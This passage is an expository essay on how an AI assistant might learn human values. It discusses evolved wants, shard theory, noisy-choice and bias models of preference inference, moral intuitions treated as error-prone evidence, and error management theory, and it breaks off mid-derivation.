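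The wheels improved from one generation to the next without participants' understanding improving to match. When participants could also pass on their theories of how the wheel worked, the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one conspicuous factor, and people who inherited such a theory explored a narrower range of settings. This should worry anyone who plans to learn values from the reasons people give, because the reasons may be worse than the practice. However, people can see at once how fast a wheel rolls, whereas slow poisoning is invisible, so the experiment does not show that people will keep a step whose benefit they never see.

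Replacing an inherited practice with an explicit theory can also go wrong. In *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), Alexander describes the fluids that doctors developed to feed patients whose digestive systems had failed. Many of the early patients developed an odd form of diabetes and died, which doctors traced to a lack of chromium. Nobody had known that people needed chromium, because almost any ordinary diet supplies enough. An assistant that cannot find the rationale for a practice should therefore hesitate to conclude that none exists. But this is a reason to preserve the practice for its effects, and it no longer applies once someone finds another way to get them.

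### Yudkowsky's argument that human wants are many

People want some things for their own sake, not for any further effect. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that evolution has left humans with many such wants. Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its genes that an organism passes on itself or helps its relatives pass on. Yudkowsky explains in five steps why people don't simply want inclusive genetic fitness.

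1. Selection has a single criterion. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies, and even survival matters only as a means to that.
2. A creature that wanted nothing but fitness is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would eat once it knew that starving creatures leave no descendants. It would also give up sweets if they became harmful.
3. Selection was in no position to produce such a creature. The creature would have to understand fitness and what promotes it, and people have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries. An engineer could write the knowledge in and redesign the brain around it, but selection modifies existing designs a little at a time.
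4. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards. Selection attached these rewards to events that followed soon after behaviour and tended to lead, much later, to offspring. Sugar in autumn becomes fat for the winter, which allows mating in spring and young in summer. The animal doesn't need to know this, because the apple tastes good.
5. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This was a much smaller change than replacing all the rewards with one goal.

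Yudkowsky describes human values as "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." People want sugar, sex, status, music and the company of their children, even when wanting them no longer helps them reproduce.

The argument makes a strong case that people do not want fitness, and contraception alone comes close to proving it. The argument is less convincing about how many separate things people want, because many reward signals could still serve one general aim, such as pleasure. It also describes what motivates people, which may be more complicated than what they would approve of after thinking about it.

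Wei Dai, who writes on the same forum, pressed this last point in 2011, suggesting that many apparent values might be mere behaviour that people would discard on reflection. A commenter replied that the complexity of human values goes well beyond tastes in food, and asked whether Dai would really discard boredom or sympathy on reflection. Dai thought it possible. Dai clearly felt boredom, but could not see why it should also be a preference. The best reason Dai could find was a dislike of things that are too easy, which seemed to come from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. The reason for keeping sympathy also became unclear after enough thought. On this view, people have to make preferences out of their intuitions, so they need a reason for each one they include.

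Another commenter argued that complexity should be the starting assumption. Few possible sets of values are simple, they said, and expecting a brain full of accidental detail to contain one is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is obviously irrelevant, such as the words some people with Tourette's syndrome blurt out, and that nobody had shown how much of the rest matters. Dai seems right that the argument from evolution cannot settle this. Reflection may not settle it either, because people will begin by protecting complicated values if they fear losing them, or by pruning if they prefer simple ones.

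Dai had raised a different doubt in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). Even if values are complex, only a few of them may matter when resources are abundant. Someone might want good friends, a garden and as many happy people in the world as possible. A modest income would cover the friends and the garden, so someone with the resources of a galaxy would spend nearly all of them on the happy people. If human values are like this, a system that learned only the few unlimited wants might satisfy most of what people care about. Dai notes that this assumes values add up independently. If happy lives are worth little without friendship, a system that left friendship out would produce little of value.

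### Whether people inherit their values or learn them

In his account, Yudkowsky starts from rewards that selection put in place, but he does not say how much of an adult's values they determine. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, these rewards determine values only indirectly. The theory is that genes supply some crude reward circuits, most of the rest of the brain starts more or less random and learns, and values are heuristics that past rewards have built up and particular situations activate.

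When a grandmother gives a child biscuits, the sugar triggers an inherited reward, which strengthens whatever the child was doing and thinking at the time. The child may come to like visiting, then to like the kitchen and her stories. Decades later, the smell of that kitchen may still make the grown child want to phone home, even though the biscuits stopped years ago. The inherited reward is simple, but the resulting value depends on one person's history and may stay dormant in other settings.

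Pope and Turner support this by arguing that genes cannot attach fear to the idea of death, because the idea probably forms in a different place in each brain and genes cannot locate it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replies that genes don't need to locate anything. Variants that happen to build a better brain spread, just as variants that build a better eye do. If the argument worked, he says, it would also show that evolution could not have produced the spine or the retina. Miller's reply shows that complicated inherited fears are possible, but not that people have them. Also, an eye develops in much the same place in everyone, while Pope and Turner's argument depends on the idea of death forming in different places.

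Miller's other evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which compares relatives to estimate how much genetic differences explain differences between people. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, average heritability was 0.49, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation. The effect of growing up in the same family was usually negligible. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and studies have found some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions and tastes in food.

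These figures count against any theory on which upbringing alone instils values, but shard theory is not such a theory. As Miller notes, heritability concerns the causes of variation, not how a trait develops. Suppose one child inherits a stronger reward for novelty than another. The two will seek out different experiences, learn different things and hold different political views at forty, and those views will be partly heritable even though each child learned them. A commenter who wrote *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, and who otherwise sides with the evolutionary psychologists, describes a similar mixture for snakes. In this account, people inherit an ability to recognise snakes as a category and to learn very quickly which ones to fear, but not the fear itself.

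The dispute affects where an assistant should look for evidence. If shard theory is right, the assistant can use knowledge of evolution to identify the original rewards but can learn little from it about the kitchen. It would need to know the person's history and watch them in many settings. If Miller is right, it could learn more from what humans have in common and even from the preferences of the person's relatives.

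Miller also argues that values differ in kind. Utility theory, the standard way to represent preferences, gives each outcome a number, so it has no good way to distinguish a liking for one flavour of jelly bean from a Muslim's refusal to eat pork. Both appear as a preference for one food over another, perhaps with a larger number for the refusal. But the same person might accept a different flavour of jelly bean for a small discount and be insulted by an offer of money to eat pork. Someone who keeps a religious food law also probably keeps other rules of the same religion, while a taste for lemon jelly beans predicts little else.

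Miller adds that people often misstate their political and religious values to impress others, but have little reason to lie about wanting an aisle seat. Miller also notes that food aversions may be fixed by age ten, while other tastes keep changing into middle age. Miller concludes that a system that has learned someone's taste in films may still be badly wrong about their religion, so developers must test each kind of value separately. The case is preliminary, and Miller reports no experiment that compares learners with and without such categories. The point about trade-offs is still persuasive, because an assistant that kept raising its offer until the Muslim user ate pork would have misunderstood the refusal, even if it had estimated the price correctly.

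### The case that values have a rational structure

De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to act on, so a learner must predict most values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem and argues that it is solvable because people value many things for the sake of other things.

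Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A system that treats every choice as a sign of what a person finds rewarding might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, which takes a means for an end. A better system would infer that she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine helps. It could then predict her attitude to things it has never seen her do, such as sharing a cup with a sick colleague. The paper writes the value of an outcome o as

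V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome in itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of a further outcome x, and the sum covers every such x. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and she rates the sore arm at −3. She expects −20 from flu without the vaccine and −5 with it, so the impact is 15 and the vaccination is worth 12 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to zero and the vaccination would be worth −3, a change that a system could not have predicted if it had recorded only the 12.

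De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistics can sometimes fill the gaps. Spotify, for example, uses other listeners' habits to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy. But this method needs a lot of data, and there is none for an outcome without precedent. Reasoning from means to ends still works in such cases, which is why we can be confident that strangers would not want a new kind of catastrophe to happen.

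This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a learner must discover each human value separately. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, because the formula still contains r(o). De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but who can give no reason for hating pain. Every chain of reasons ends somewhere, and the formula doesn't specify how many endpoints there are. The paper also cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain compares options on a common scale, but this doesn't reduce the number of endpoints, because someone can weigh the survival of the tiger against a toothache without either explaining the other. The most likely picture combines the two accounts, with many basic wants and far more that follow from them.

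### Why the wants themselves may be the target

Suppose an assistant learns that its user's love of woodland probably descends from a preference for places with food and water. It might reason that a supermarket now meets those needs better, and suggest spending Sundays there. The suggestion is absurd because the user values being in the woods for its own sake.

The same reasoning applies to any basic want. Selection favoured the liking for woodland because of its effects on reproduction, but the person who has it wants the trees and the quiet for their own sake. If the assistant's job is to serve what the person wants, it has no reason to interfere just because the liking no longer aids reproduction. If it removed the liking anyway, the user would lose something and nobody would gain, because selection has no interests. Yudkowsky adds that people who learn about fitness find it a dull thing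 to live for, and he sees no problem with this reaction having evolved too.

The argument succeeds, but it only rules out corrections that aim at reproduction. It doesn't rule out correcting a want that conflicts with the person's other wants. The hiker on an Irish trail might gladly lose the habit of jumping at ropes for the sake of comfort and safety, which here have nothing to do with leaving descendants.

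Alexander's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* clarifies the difficulty by describing how rules of thumb turn into values. People first rely on a feeling in place of a calculation they could not carry out. They then explain the feeling by positing some essence in the world, and may end up valuing that essence for its own sake.

| What a calculation would work out | The feeling that replaces it | The essence | The resulting value |
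|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find food and shelter | Contentment among plants | Nature | Preserve wilderness even if this benefits nobody |
| How to deter wrongdoing | Anger at a wrong | Justice | Make wrongdoers suffer even if this prevents no crime |
| How to earn help and standing | Distress at others' suffering | Utility | Do as much good as possible, whatever else it achieves |

Alexander stages a debate between someone who wants to punish criminals regardless of deterrence and someone who wants to keep Yellowstone National Park even if paving it over would pay. The park's defender says that the wish to punish is an obsolete rule misfiring. The other replies that the same is true of the wish to keep the park, which began as a way to find elk. The defender's best answer is that punishment aims at suffering, which conflicts with other values that both of them hold. This answer relies on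 the conflict and makes no use of the evolutionary history, which is much the same in both cases. The last row of the table shows why the history could not have helped. If an origin as a rule of thumb disqualified a value, it would disqualify concern for others too. (Whether such origins undermine moral beliefs is a separate question.)

### Risk aversion as a test case

The forum post *Terminal Bias*, from early 2012, applies the argument to a less attractive candidate, risk aversion. Its author had met people who claimed risk aversion as a terminal value, something they wanted for its own sake. The post argues that it is a bias and suggests how it evolved. Planning for the worst case takes much less computation than weighing every possibility, and it works well against clever opponents, as in chess. If human intelligence evolved largely to outwit other people, we should expect a habit of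 guarding against the worst. But this explanation convinces only people who don't already value the habit.

Part of the disagreement is about what "risk-averse" means. A commenter points out that economists call people risk-averse when each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such a person may sensibly prefer a certain $1 billion to a 90 per cent chance of $2 billion. If the second billion adds only a tenth as much to their life as the first, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the sure thing. Another commenter wants the safety and stability that caution brings. This is also an ordinary preference, because a calm life is an outcome that can be counted along with the money. An assistant would find risk aversion as a value in itself only in someone who still refused the better gamble after the assistant had properly counted the worry and what the money is worth to them. Such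 people may exist, but most of those who defend their caution probably have one of the other reasons.

Love is a harder case for the author. It also evolved, and an unemotional strategy might serve its original function better, but the author does not want to replace it and cannot at first say how this differs from defending risk aversion. The author then proposes treating bias and value as two ends of a scale. On this view, all these mechanisms are part of what we value, and we should override the ones that undermine the others. One commenter objected that they had made career sacrifices for love and did not regret them. The author replied that every value uses up time and money, whereas risk aversion and hindsight bias damage a person's ability to decide how to use them.

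The distinction between spending resources and misallocating them explains why an assistant may correct a price influenced by the user's social security number but should not talk the user out of a marriage. It cannot settle the hardest case, in which someone values caution for its own sake. That person considers the money lost by refusing good gambles worth giving up, just as the commenter considered the career worth giving up. Calling the loss a misallocation assumes that caution is not worth spending money on, which is the point in dispute. This is another normative assumption, though a more plausible one than the assumption that whatever evolved for a purpose should serve that purpose.

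### Defining human values by their evolution

A learner that targets people's basic wants still needs to know which attitudes count. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, from late 2025, Roger Dearnaley proposes counting the evolved adaptations that concern outcomes. Dearnaley presents this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley objects that nobody knows whether that process would converge on a single answer.

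The evolutionary definition does not give a single ranking of outcomes either. Dearnaley says that shared moral intuitions give only a partial ordering, meaning that they rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. For example, intuition ranks a society that puts freedom first and a society that puts cohesion first above human extinction, but does not rank the two societies against each other. Of the six ways to rank these three futures, two fit these intuitions, and an AI system could follow either. Many utility functions are therefore compatible with human values, many more are not, and the border between them is fuzzy. Intuition gives little or no guidance on subjects far from anything our ancestors dealt with.

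Dearnaley does not claim that the details are available now, and concedes that much of evolutionary psychology is plausible stories that are hard to test. The definition only identifies what researchers, human or artificial, should investigate. In the comments, Dearnaley adds that one description of human values fits in the genome. That is true in a sense, but the genome can't replace a compact rationale, because nobody can read from it whether someone would sell a parent's letters.

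One of two central objections in the comments on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* is that human values conflict. People fight over them every day, and a commenter estimates that politics divides people about equally on matters that cannot be left to individuals. Dearnaley answers that the definition covers only what the great majority share. It could also include conditional values. For example, if people who grew up in dangerous times reliably cared more about cohesion, that tendency might itself be an adaptation. Limiting the definition to shared values makes it consistent but less useful. As the commenter says, a notion of value should at least allow someone to make a decision, and this one gives no guidance where people most need help deciding.

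The other objection is that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, so a system that inferred human values from evolution would probably learn to favour its own group. Dearnaley agrees that humans were tribal on the savannah, but argues that in a connected world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe because the old instinct about the size of a tribe no longer fits. The commenter replies that technologically advanced tribes are destroying one another now.

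Dearnaley's answer may be good advice, but it gives up the idea of learning evolved values as they are. Favouring one's own group is as plausible an evolved preference about outcomes as a love of flowers. To exclude or redirect it, Dearnaley relies on what people would conclude if they thought about their situation, and for maladaptive values generally the post uses something like extrapolated volition. Another commenter says this makes the proposal more an extension of Yudkowsky's idea than an alternative to it, and Dearnaley largely agrees.

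The definition also leaves out many things that individuals care about, since nobody evolved to support Liverpool or treasure a particular bundle of letters. Sotala instead defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of how good things are. This covers learned attachments, which shard theory would lead us to expect. But such a representation could encode the hiker's dislike of ropes as easily as love of a grandmother, so this definition does not separate biases from values either.

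### What a learner loses without a rationale

The most obvious drawback of learning values as they are is the amount of data it can take. Suppose ten yes-or-no circumstances might affect whether the owner would part with the letters, such as whether the buyer is a museum and whether a sister agrees. They combine in 1,024 ways. If the verdict depends on just one of the ten, the assistant can identify it and the direction of its effect with five well-chosen questions. If the verdicts follow no pattern, the assistant needs all 1,024 answers, because it could not predict the last one even from the other 1,023. Real values fall somewhere between these extremes, but people also answer inconsistently, so the assistant would have to ask many questions more than once.

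New cases are a worse problem, because more data about familiar cases may not help. Suppose a company offers to turn the letters into a voice that talks like the dead parent. If the rule against selling letters exists to preserve evidence, the assistant can tell that it doesn't apply to the offer. If the owner's feeling has no rationale, the assistant can only look for similar cases, and it doesn't know which similarities matter, since the voice resembles a photograph in some ways and a forgery in others. Asking the owner is better than guessing, although the owner may have no settled view until they hear the voice.

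Miller suspects that a very capable system that learned from every book, film, purchase and vote on record could in principle recover the full structure of human values. It would still be hard to check the result. People can test a short principle by working out what it implies and looking for a case where it fails. With a model that has no summary, they could only sample its verdicts, which would tell them least about the unfamiliar cases they most needed to check. Because human intuition has gaps, Dearnaley advises avoiding irreversible choices that people might regret. The assistant can follow this advice without knowing why the letters matter, because an owner who keeps them can still sell them next year.

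## Intuitions as noisy evidence of something else

The owner of the letters may simply want to keep them. But if intuitions are evidence of something else, the refusal to sell is evidence of some further fact, just as the hiker's jump is evidence of a wish not to be bitten. An assistant that treats intuitions this way has to decide what kind of fact it is looking for.

The intuition might be evidence of an underlying preference, such as a wish to stay close to the parent, or of a moral truth, perhaps that selling the letters would be wrong whatever the owner prefers. A neighbour's opinion of the sale hardly matters if the assistant is looking for the owner's preference, but if it is looking for a moral truth, that opinion is the same kind of evidence as the owner's, and both people may be mistaken. The assistant could also find one without the other, because people can be clear about wanting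 something that is wrong.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Preferences come first. Suppose someone takes a cigarette on nine evenings in ten, regrets it every time and wishes to quit. The usual model of noisy choice is the one that the hiker's assistant used. For actions with later consequences, researchers write it as

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after action a, including whatever follows from it. As with the ropes, a learner works backwards from how often the person takes each option:

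Q(smoke) − Q(abstain) = (1/β) · ln(0.9 / 0.1)

With β at 1, this is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the learner estimates that the smoker prefers smoking by 2.2 units. If the smoker would rank abstaining 1 unit higher, the estimate is off by 3.2 units and ranks the two options in the wrong order. Assuming a different β changes the size of the estimated preference but not which option it favors.

More data makes things worse in one respect, because the learner grows more confident in the same wrong answer. The standard error falls tenfold, from about 0.33 after 100 evenings to about 0.03 after 10,000 evenings, or 27 years.

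### Modelling the mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, tries to fix this by modelling particular mistakes, with a similar smoker as an example. Its learner considers many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how they discount the future and how noisy their choices are. It computes how likely each would be to do what it observed. The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means a more impatient person.

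In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch is closer to where she started, so she would probably have gone to that one if she had simply wanted a donut.

Discounting could produce this walk, as an example with invented numbers shows. A donut is worth 6 to Alice when she eats it and −4 a step later, when she regrets it. The vegetarian meal is worth 2 when she eats it and 6 a step later, and k is 1. At the start, the first donut shop is two steps away, the second is three and the café is five. Their discounted values are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.2, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, the donut is worth 4 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 2.2.

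Alice is naive, meaning she does not foresee this change. Beth has similar preferences but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The learner infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the donut. If Beth's route passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may instead have chosen it because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop had closed.

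In the most useful case, the same person eats donuts in two episodes and reaches the café in a third. A learner that allows only for noise concludes that the person prefers donuts. The fuller model assigns a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because it can explain the donuts as temptation and the café visit as a deliberate detour.

The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without that background, other participants more often suggested that the walker had a false belief or just liked one shop better. For the three episodes, a slight majority (54 per cent of 50 participants) thought the person preferred the café, although counting visits alone would have favoured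 donuts.

The experiment shows that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that those interpretations are correct. The researchers acknowledge this and want a better standard than human judgment. Their model also avoids the impossibility result only by assuming that Alice really wants whatever she would choose without discounting.

### When a bias makes preferences easier to infer

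*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. Suppose several people all prefer tea to coffee, some slightly and some strongly. If they choose perfectly, they take tea every time, and an observer never learns how much they care. If they choose noisily, those with a stronger preference take tea more often, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell them apart. The paper proves that in some decision problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while noisy behaviour reveals it completely.

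Systematic biases can help for the same reason. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. Drivers who plan far enough ahead merge between two cars whether they care a lot about speed or only a little. Short-sighted drivers who care a lot about speed go off the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers merge. An observer assigned probabilities to four possible rewards, with a larger penalty the less probability it gave the true one. Equal probabilities give a penalty of 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.383, but watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four rewards to two.

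Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrational person in 20 small random decision problems. The eight included optimists, people who overestimated or underestimated their control over events, and people who cared only about the best moment of an experience. Given enough data, all but one kind revealed more about their values than a rational person did, for at least some strengths of the bias. The exception was the kind whose bias distorts the size of gains and losses.

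In these comparisons the observer knew exactly which bias the person had. When it instead assumed the person's choices were just noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Rough knowledge of the bias still helped. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed noise, and so did an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

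Similarly, when a hiker jumps because they mistook a rope for a snake, the jump is evidence of how they feel about snakes, provided the assistant knows about the mistake. On a trail without snakes, the assistant would get no such evidence from a hiker who never made that mistake.

Chan and colleagues had good reason to use simulated people. Testing a learner on real people would require knowing what those people truly want, which experimenters could learn only from behaviour or reports that the same biases may affect. The simulations therefore show how much an accurate account of human biases would help a learner, but not how to get one.

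### Resource rationality

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to model human biases using a general principle called resource rationality. Designers who modelled each known bias separately would miss any that psychologists have not discovered. According to the principle, much apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, people choose the way of deciding that works best after allowing for the time and effort it takes. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning when time is short. Researchers can also use the principle to identify possible biases that nobody has looked for yet, and then test for them.

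Suppose a traveller buys the first adequate insurance policy for $40, although two hours of searching would have found the same cover for $30. Under a noisy choice model, this is weak evidence that the traveller prefers the more expensive policy. Under a resource-rational model, it implies that the traveller did not expect the search to be worth two hours. An assistant that can search in a second should therefore buy the $30 policy.

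Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a forgiving standard of rationality. It leaves room for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. A smoker's plan to quit, made on a calm day, would count for more than a cigarette smoked during an argument. The standard links preferences to what people would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed, rather than directly to what they did.

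Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may also avoid the impossibility result, which a preference for simple explanations does not avoid. If so, it does this by adding the normative assumption that people are trying to do well and fall short mainly for lack of resources. This assumption is plausible in the insurance example, but less plausible for someone who broods on a grudge for weeks and wants revenge more with each day of thought. It also leaves out errors that selection favoured for reasons other than saving mental effort.

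### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

All these methods assume that a person has definite preferences and that mistakes hide them. Many economists assume the same when they try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that psychology gives no reason to think such preferences exist.

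In an experiment on coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice of leaving with a mug or with money. It is hard to justify one valuation being more than double the other, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

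Infante and colleagues argue that the economists' approach treats each person as if a perfectly rational chooser lived inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists do not believe this literally, but they need someone to have the correct valuation of the mug. Infante and colleagues argue against identifying this inner chooser with slow, reflective thinking, because fast, automatic thinking evolved first and reflection was a later addition that mostly supports it. There is no obvious reason to expect reflection alone to produce complete and consistent preferences.

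A thought experiment makes the objection clearer. Joe tends to take whichever food the cafeteria displays more prominently, cream cake or fruit. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues think the display could still affect his choice. His reasoning may not settle how much enjoyment to give up for his health, and if it doesn't, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever food attracts him at that moment.

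They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more for energy when another company sells the same product for less. Price ranks those offers independently of anyone's feelings, but there is no similar standard for choosing between fruit and cake.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that we can often identify a person's corrected preference without imagining an inner chooser. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that he would be better off with the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, extend the example so that Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he thinks that life should have room for small pleasures and would regret having only fruit. Hausman's conclusion follows only if Joe's judgement at the mirror has more authority than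 his judgement in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which judgement reflects his true self, but his answer might also depend on which of the two places he is in when we ask.

A better reply could define Joe's corrected preferences as the ones he would have if he removed the contradictions from his attitudes and otherwise changed them as little as possible. This definition concerns how his attitudes fit together, so it does not require the right answer to exist somewhere inside him already, or a hidden process of perfect reasoning. For example, if Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit today, and still intends to eat cake, at least one of those attitudes has to change.

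This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it often leaves more than one possible correction. Joe could choose the fruit, or he could decide that one cake will not harm his health. A student who values a mug at $3.12 or $7.12, depending on the question, could become consistent by changing either figure. The objection therefore does not defeat the view that intuitions are evidence, but it limits where a learner can rely on that view. Davey similarly writes that learners could make progress with predictable patterns like Alice's, but that biases are often less clear.

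A learner may have to act even when the evidence doesn't settle what a person wants. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about health risks contradict one another. One proposal is to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and losses, remove those distortions, and act on the preferences that remain. Infante and colleagues accept this as a way to make inconsistent data fit a usable model, as long as nobody claims that it uncovers the patient's true preferences. An assistant in the doctor's position should also check whether other reasonable ways of resolving the inconsistencies would change the decision.

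### Moral intuitions as data

If intuitions are evidence of moral truth, a system can compare many people's judgments about the same question. Beckstead (2013) proposes treating moral intuitions like a scientist's measurements, and moral theories like the curves that might fit them. A scientist with seven measurements can always find a wiggly curve that passes through all of them, but it will usually predict the eighth worse than a smooth curve that misses a few, because it also fits the measurement errors. A moral theory that fits every intuition may likewise fit the errors in those intuitions.

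A theory's probability depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts people's intuitions, given what we know about their errors. The more error we expect, the less the intuitions should affect our judgment, and the more we have to rely on background knowledge and general standards such as simplicity.

Suppose intuitions of a certain kind are right 60 per cent of the time, and two theories are equally likely at first. If one such intuition contradicts the first theory and supports the second, the first theory's probability falls to 40 per cent. If five other intuitions, each with independent errors, support the first theory against the second, its probability rises to 84 per cent despite the counterexample. Beckstead therefore criticises philosophers who reject an otherwise good theory because of a few awkward cases.

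Critics may answer that they can easily invent more awkward cases of the same type. If there were five cases in total and the errors in our intuitions about them were independent, the probability of the first theory would fall to 12 per cent. But if a single bias produces all five intuitions, the last four add no evidence and the probability stays at 40 per cent.

Beckstead allows that a single counterexample can be powerful. Average utilitarianism holds that one outcome is better than another if people are better off on average. This implies that we could improve a hell by adding people who suffer slightly less than those already there. Its supporters did not intend this implication, and most people are confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

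Beckstead expects moral error to be common, partly because earlier societies confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women. Philosophers are prone to error too. Aristotle defended slavery, and in a more recent experiment, the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected their judgments, as it did other people's. Someone who thinks morality consists only of what people would want on reflection might see fewer errors in this history, since some slaveholders may have been consistent by their own standards. Beckstead counts this against such a view. For those who accept it anyway, looking for moral truth is another search for underlying preferences, with the same difficulty as in the case of Joe's cake.

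### Random error and shared error

Beckstead uses two compasses to explain the difference between two kinds of error. The first wavers around north, so you can find north by watching it long enough. The second wavers around a single reading taken from the first. It is better than no compass, but watching it longer only gives a more precise reading of the wrong direction.

The standard formula for the error of an average makes this exact. Suppose each judgment equals the truth, plus an error b that everyone shares, plus a random error that differs from person to person and has standard deviation σ. When we average n judgments, the random errors tend to cancel but b remains. The expected squared error of the average is

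b² + σ²/n

If the shared error b is 2 and the random error has a standard deviation σ of 10, a single judgment has an expected squared error of 104, almost all of it random. Averaging a hundred judgments reduces this to 5, but averaging ten thousand reduces it only to 4.01. The expected squared error never falls below 4 however many people we ask, whereas 25 people with no shared error would be enough to reach 4. A learner that ignored b would also be far too confident. With ten thousand judgments, it would report a standard error of 0.1 when its answer was off by about 2.

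Asking a wider range of people reduces only the errors that differ among them. A survey of forty countries could average out the effects of many local customs, but it would leave any errors that come from a shared evolutionary history. Agreement across continents therefore suggests that an intuition is not a local custom, but it is weaker evidence that the intuition is correct than the same agreement would be among judges whose errors had separate causes.

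### The price of 200,000 birds

A survey from the early 1990s gives a possible example of a shared error. The economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group considered 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

If saving a hundred times as many birds is close to a hundred times as valuable, these answers are badly wrong, and asking more people would not have corrected them. One explanation is that people pictured a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the picture made them feel. Beckstead calls the pattern scope insensitivity and reports that it also occurs with human suffering. People would pay about the same to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000, unless they considered the two numbers together. Beckstead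 argues that limited budgets cannot explain this.

Critics of the bird survey pointed out that it also described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population. People who focused on the percentages would have seen three small losses. Another experiment Beckstead describes suggests that people do respond to proportions. Participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Beckstead regards this as an error too, because if the preference were correct, an aid agency could strengthen our duty to help refugees by dividing a large camp into smaller ones.

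The answers about birds may also be accurate evidence of what people consider a fair contribution to a good cause. If people understood the question that way, $80 could be a sensible answer for any number of birds. A system would then be wrong to use the answers to estimate what the birds are worth, but the people who gave them would not have made a mistake. We cannot tell from the survey whether there is a shared error, or how large it is, until we know which question people were answering.

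A shared error does little harm once we know its size and direction, just as a scale that reads two kilograms too heavy is still useful to someone who knows that it does. Researchers could look for an error in the bird case by changing a number that ought to matter. The owner's feeling about the letters involves no such number, so a learner would need to know something about what produced the feeling to find out whether it is too strong or too weak.

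## Error management theory: why a good rule can be wrong most of the time

Error management theory explains where a shared error might come from and predicts its direction. According to the theory, when one kind of error did more harm than another over evolutionary history, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind. If so, the hiker could be wrong almost every time they jump and still be following a good rule.

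### When to respond to a possible danger

The hiker can make two kinds of mistake. Jumping at a rope is a false alarm, and walking on towards a snake is a miss. Let p be the probability that the object is a snake, given how it looks. Jumping is a mistake only if there is no snake, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C(false alarm). Walking on has an expected cost of p · C(miss). The hiker does better to jump when

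p · C(miss) > (1 − p) · C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

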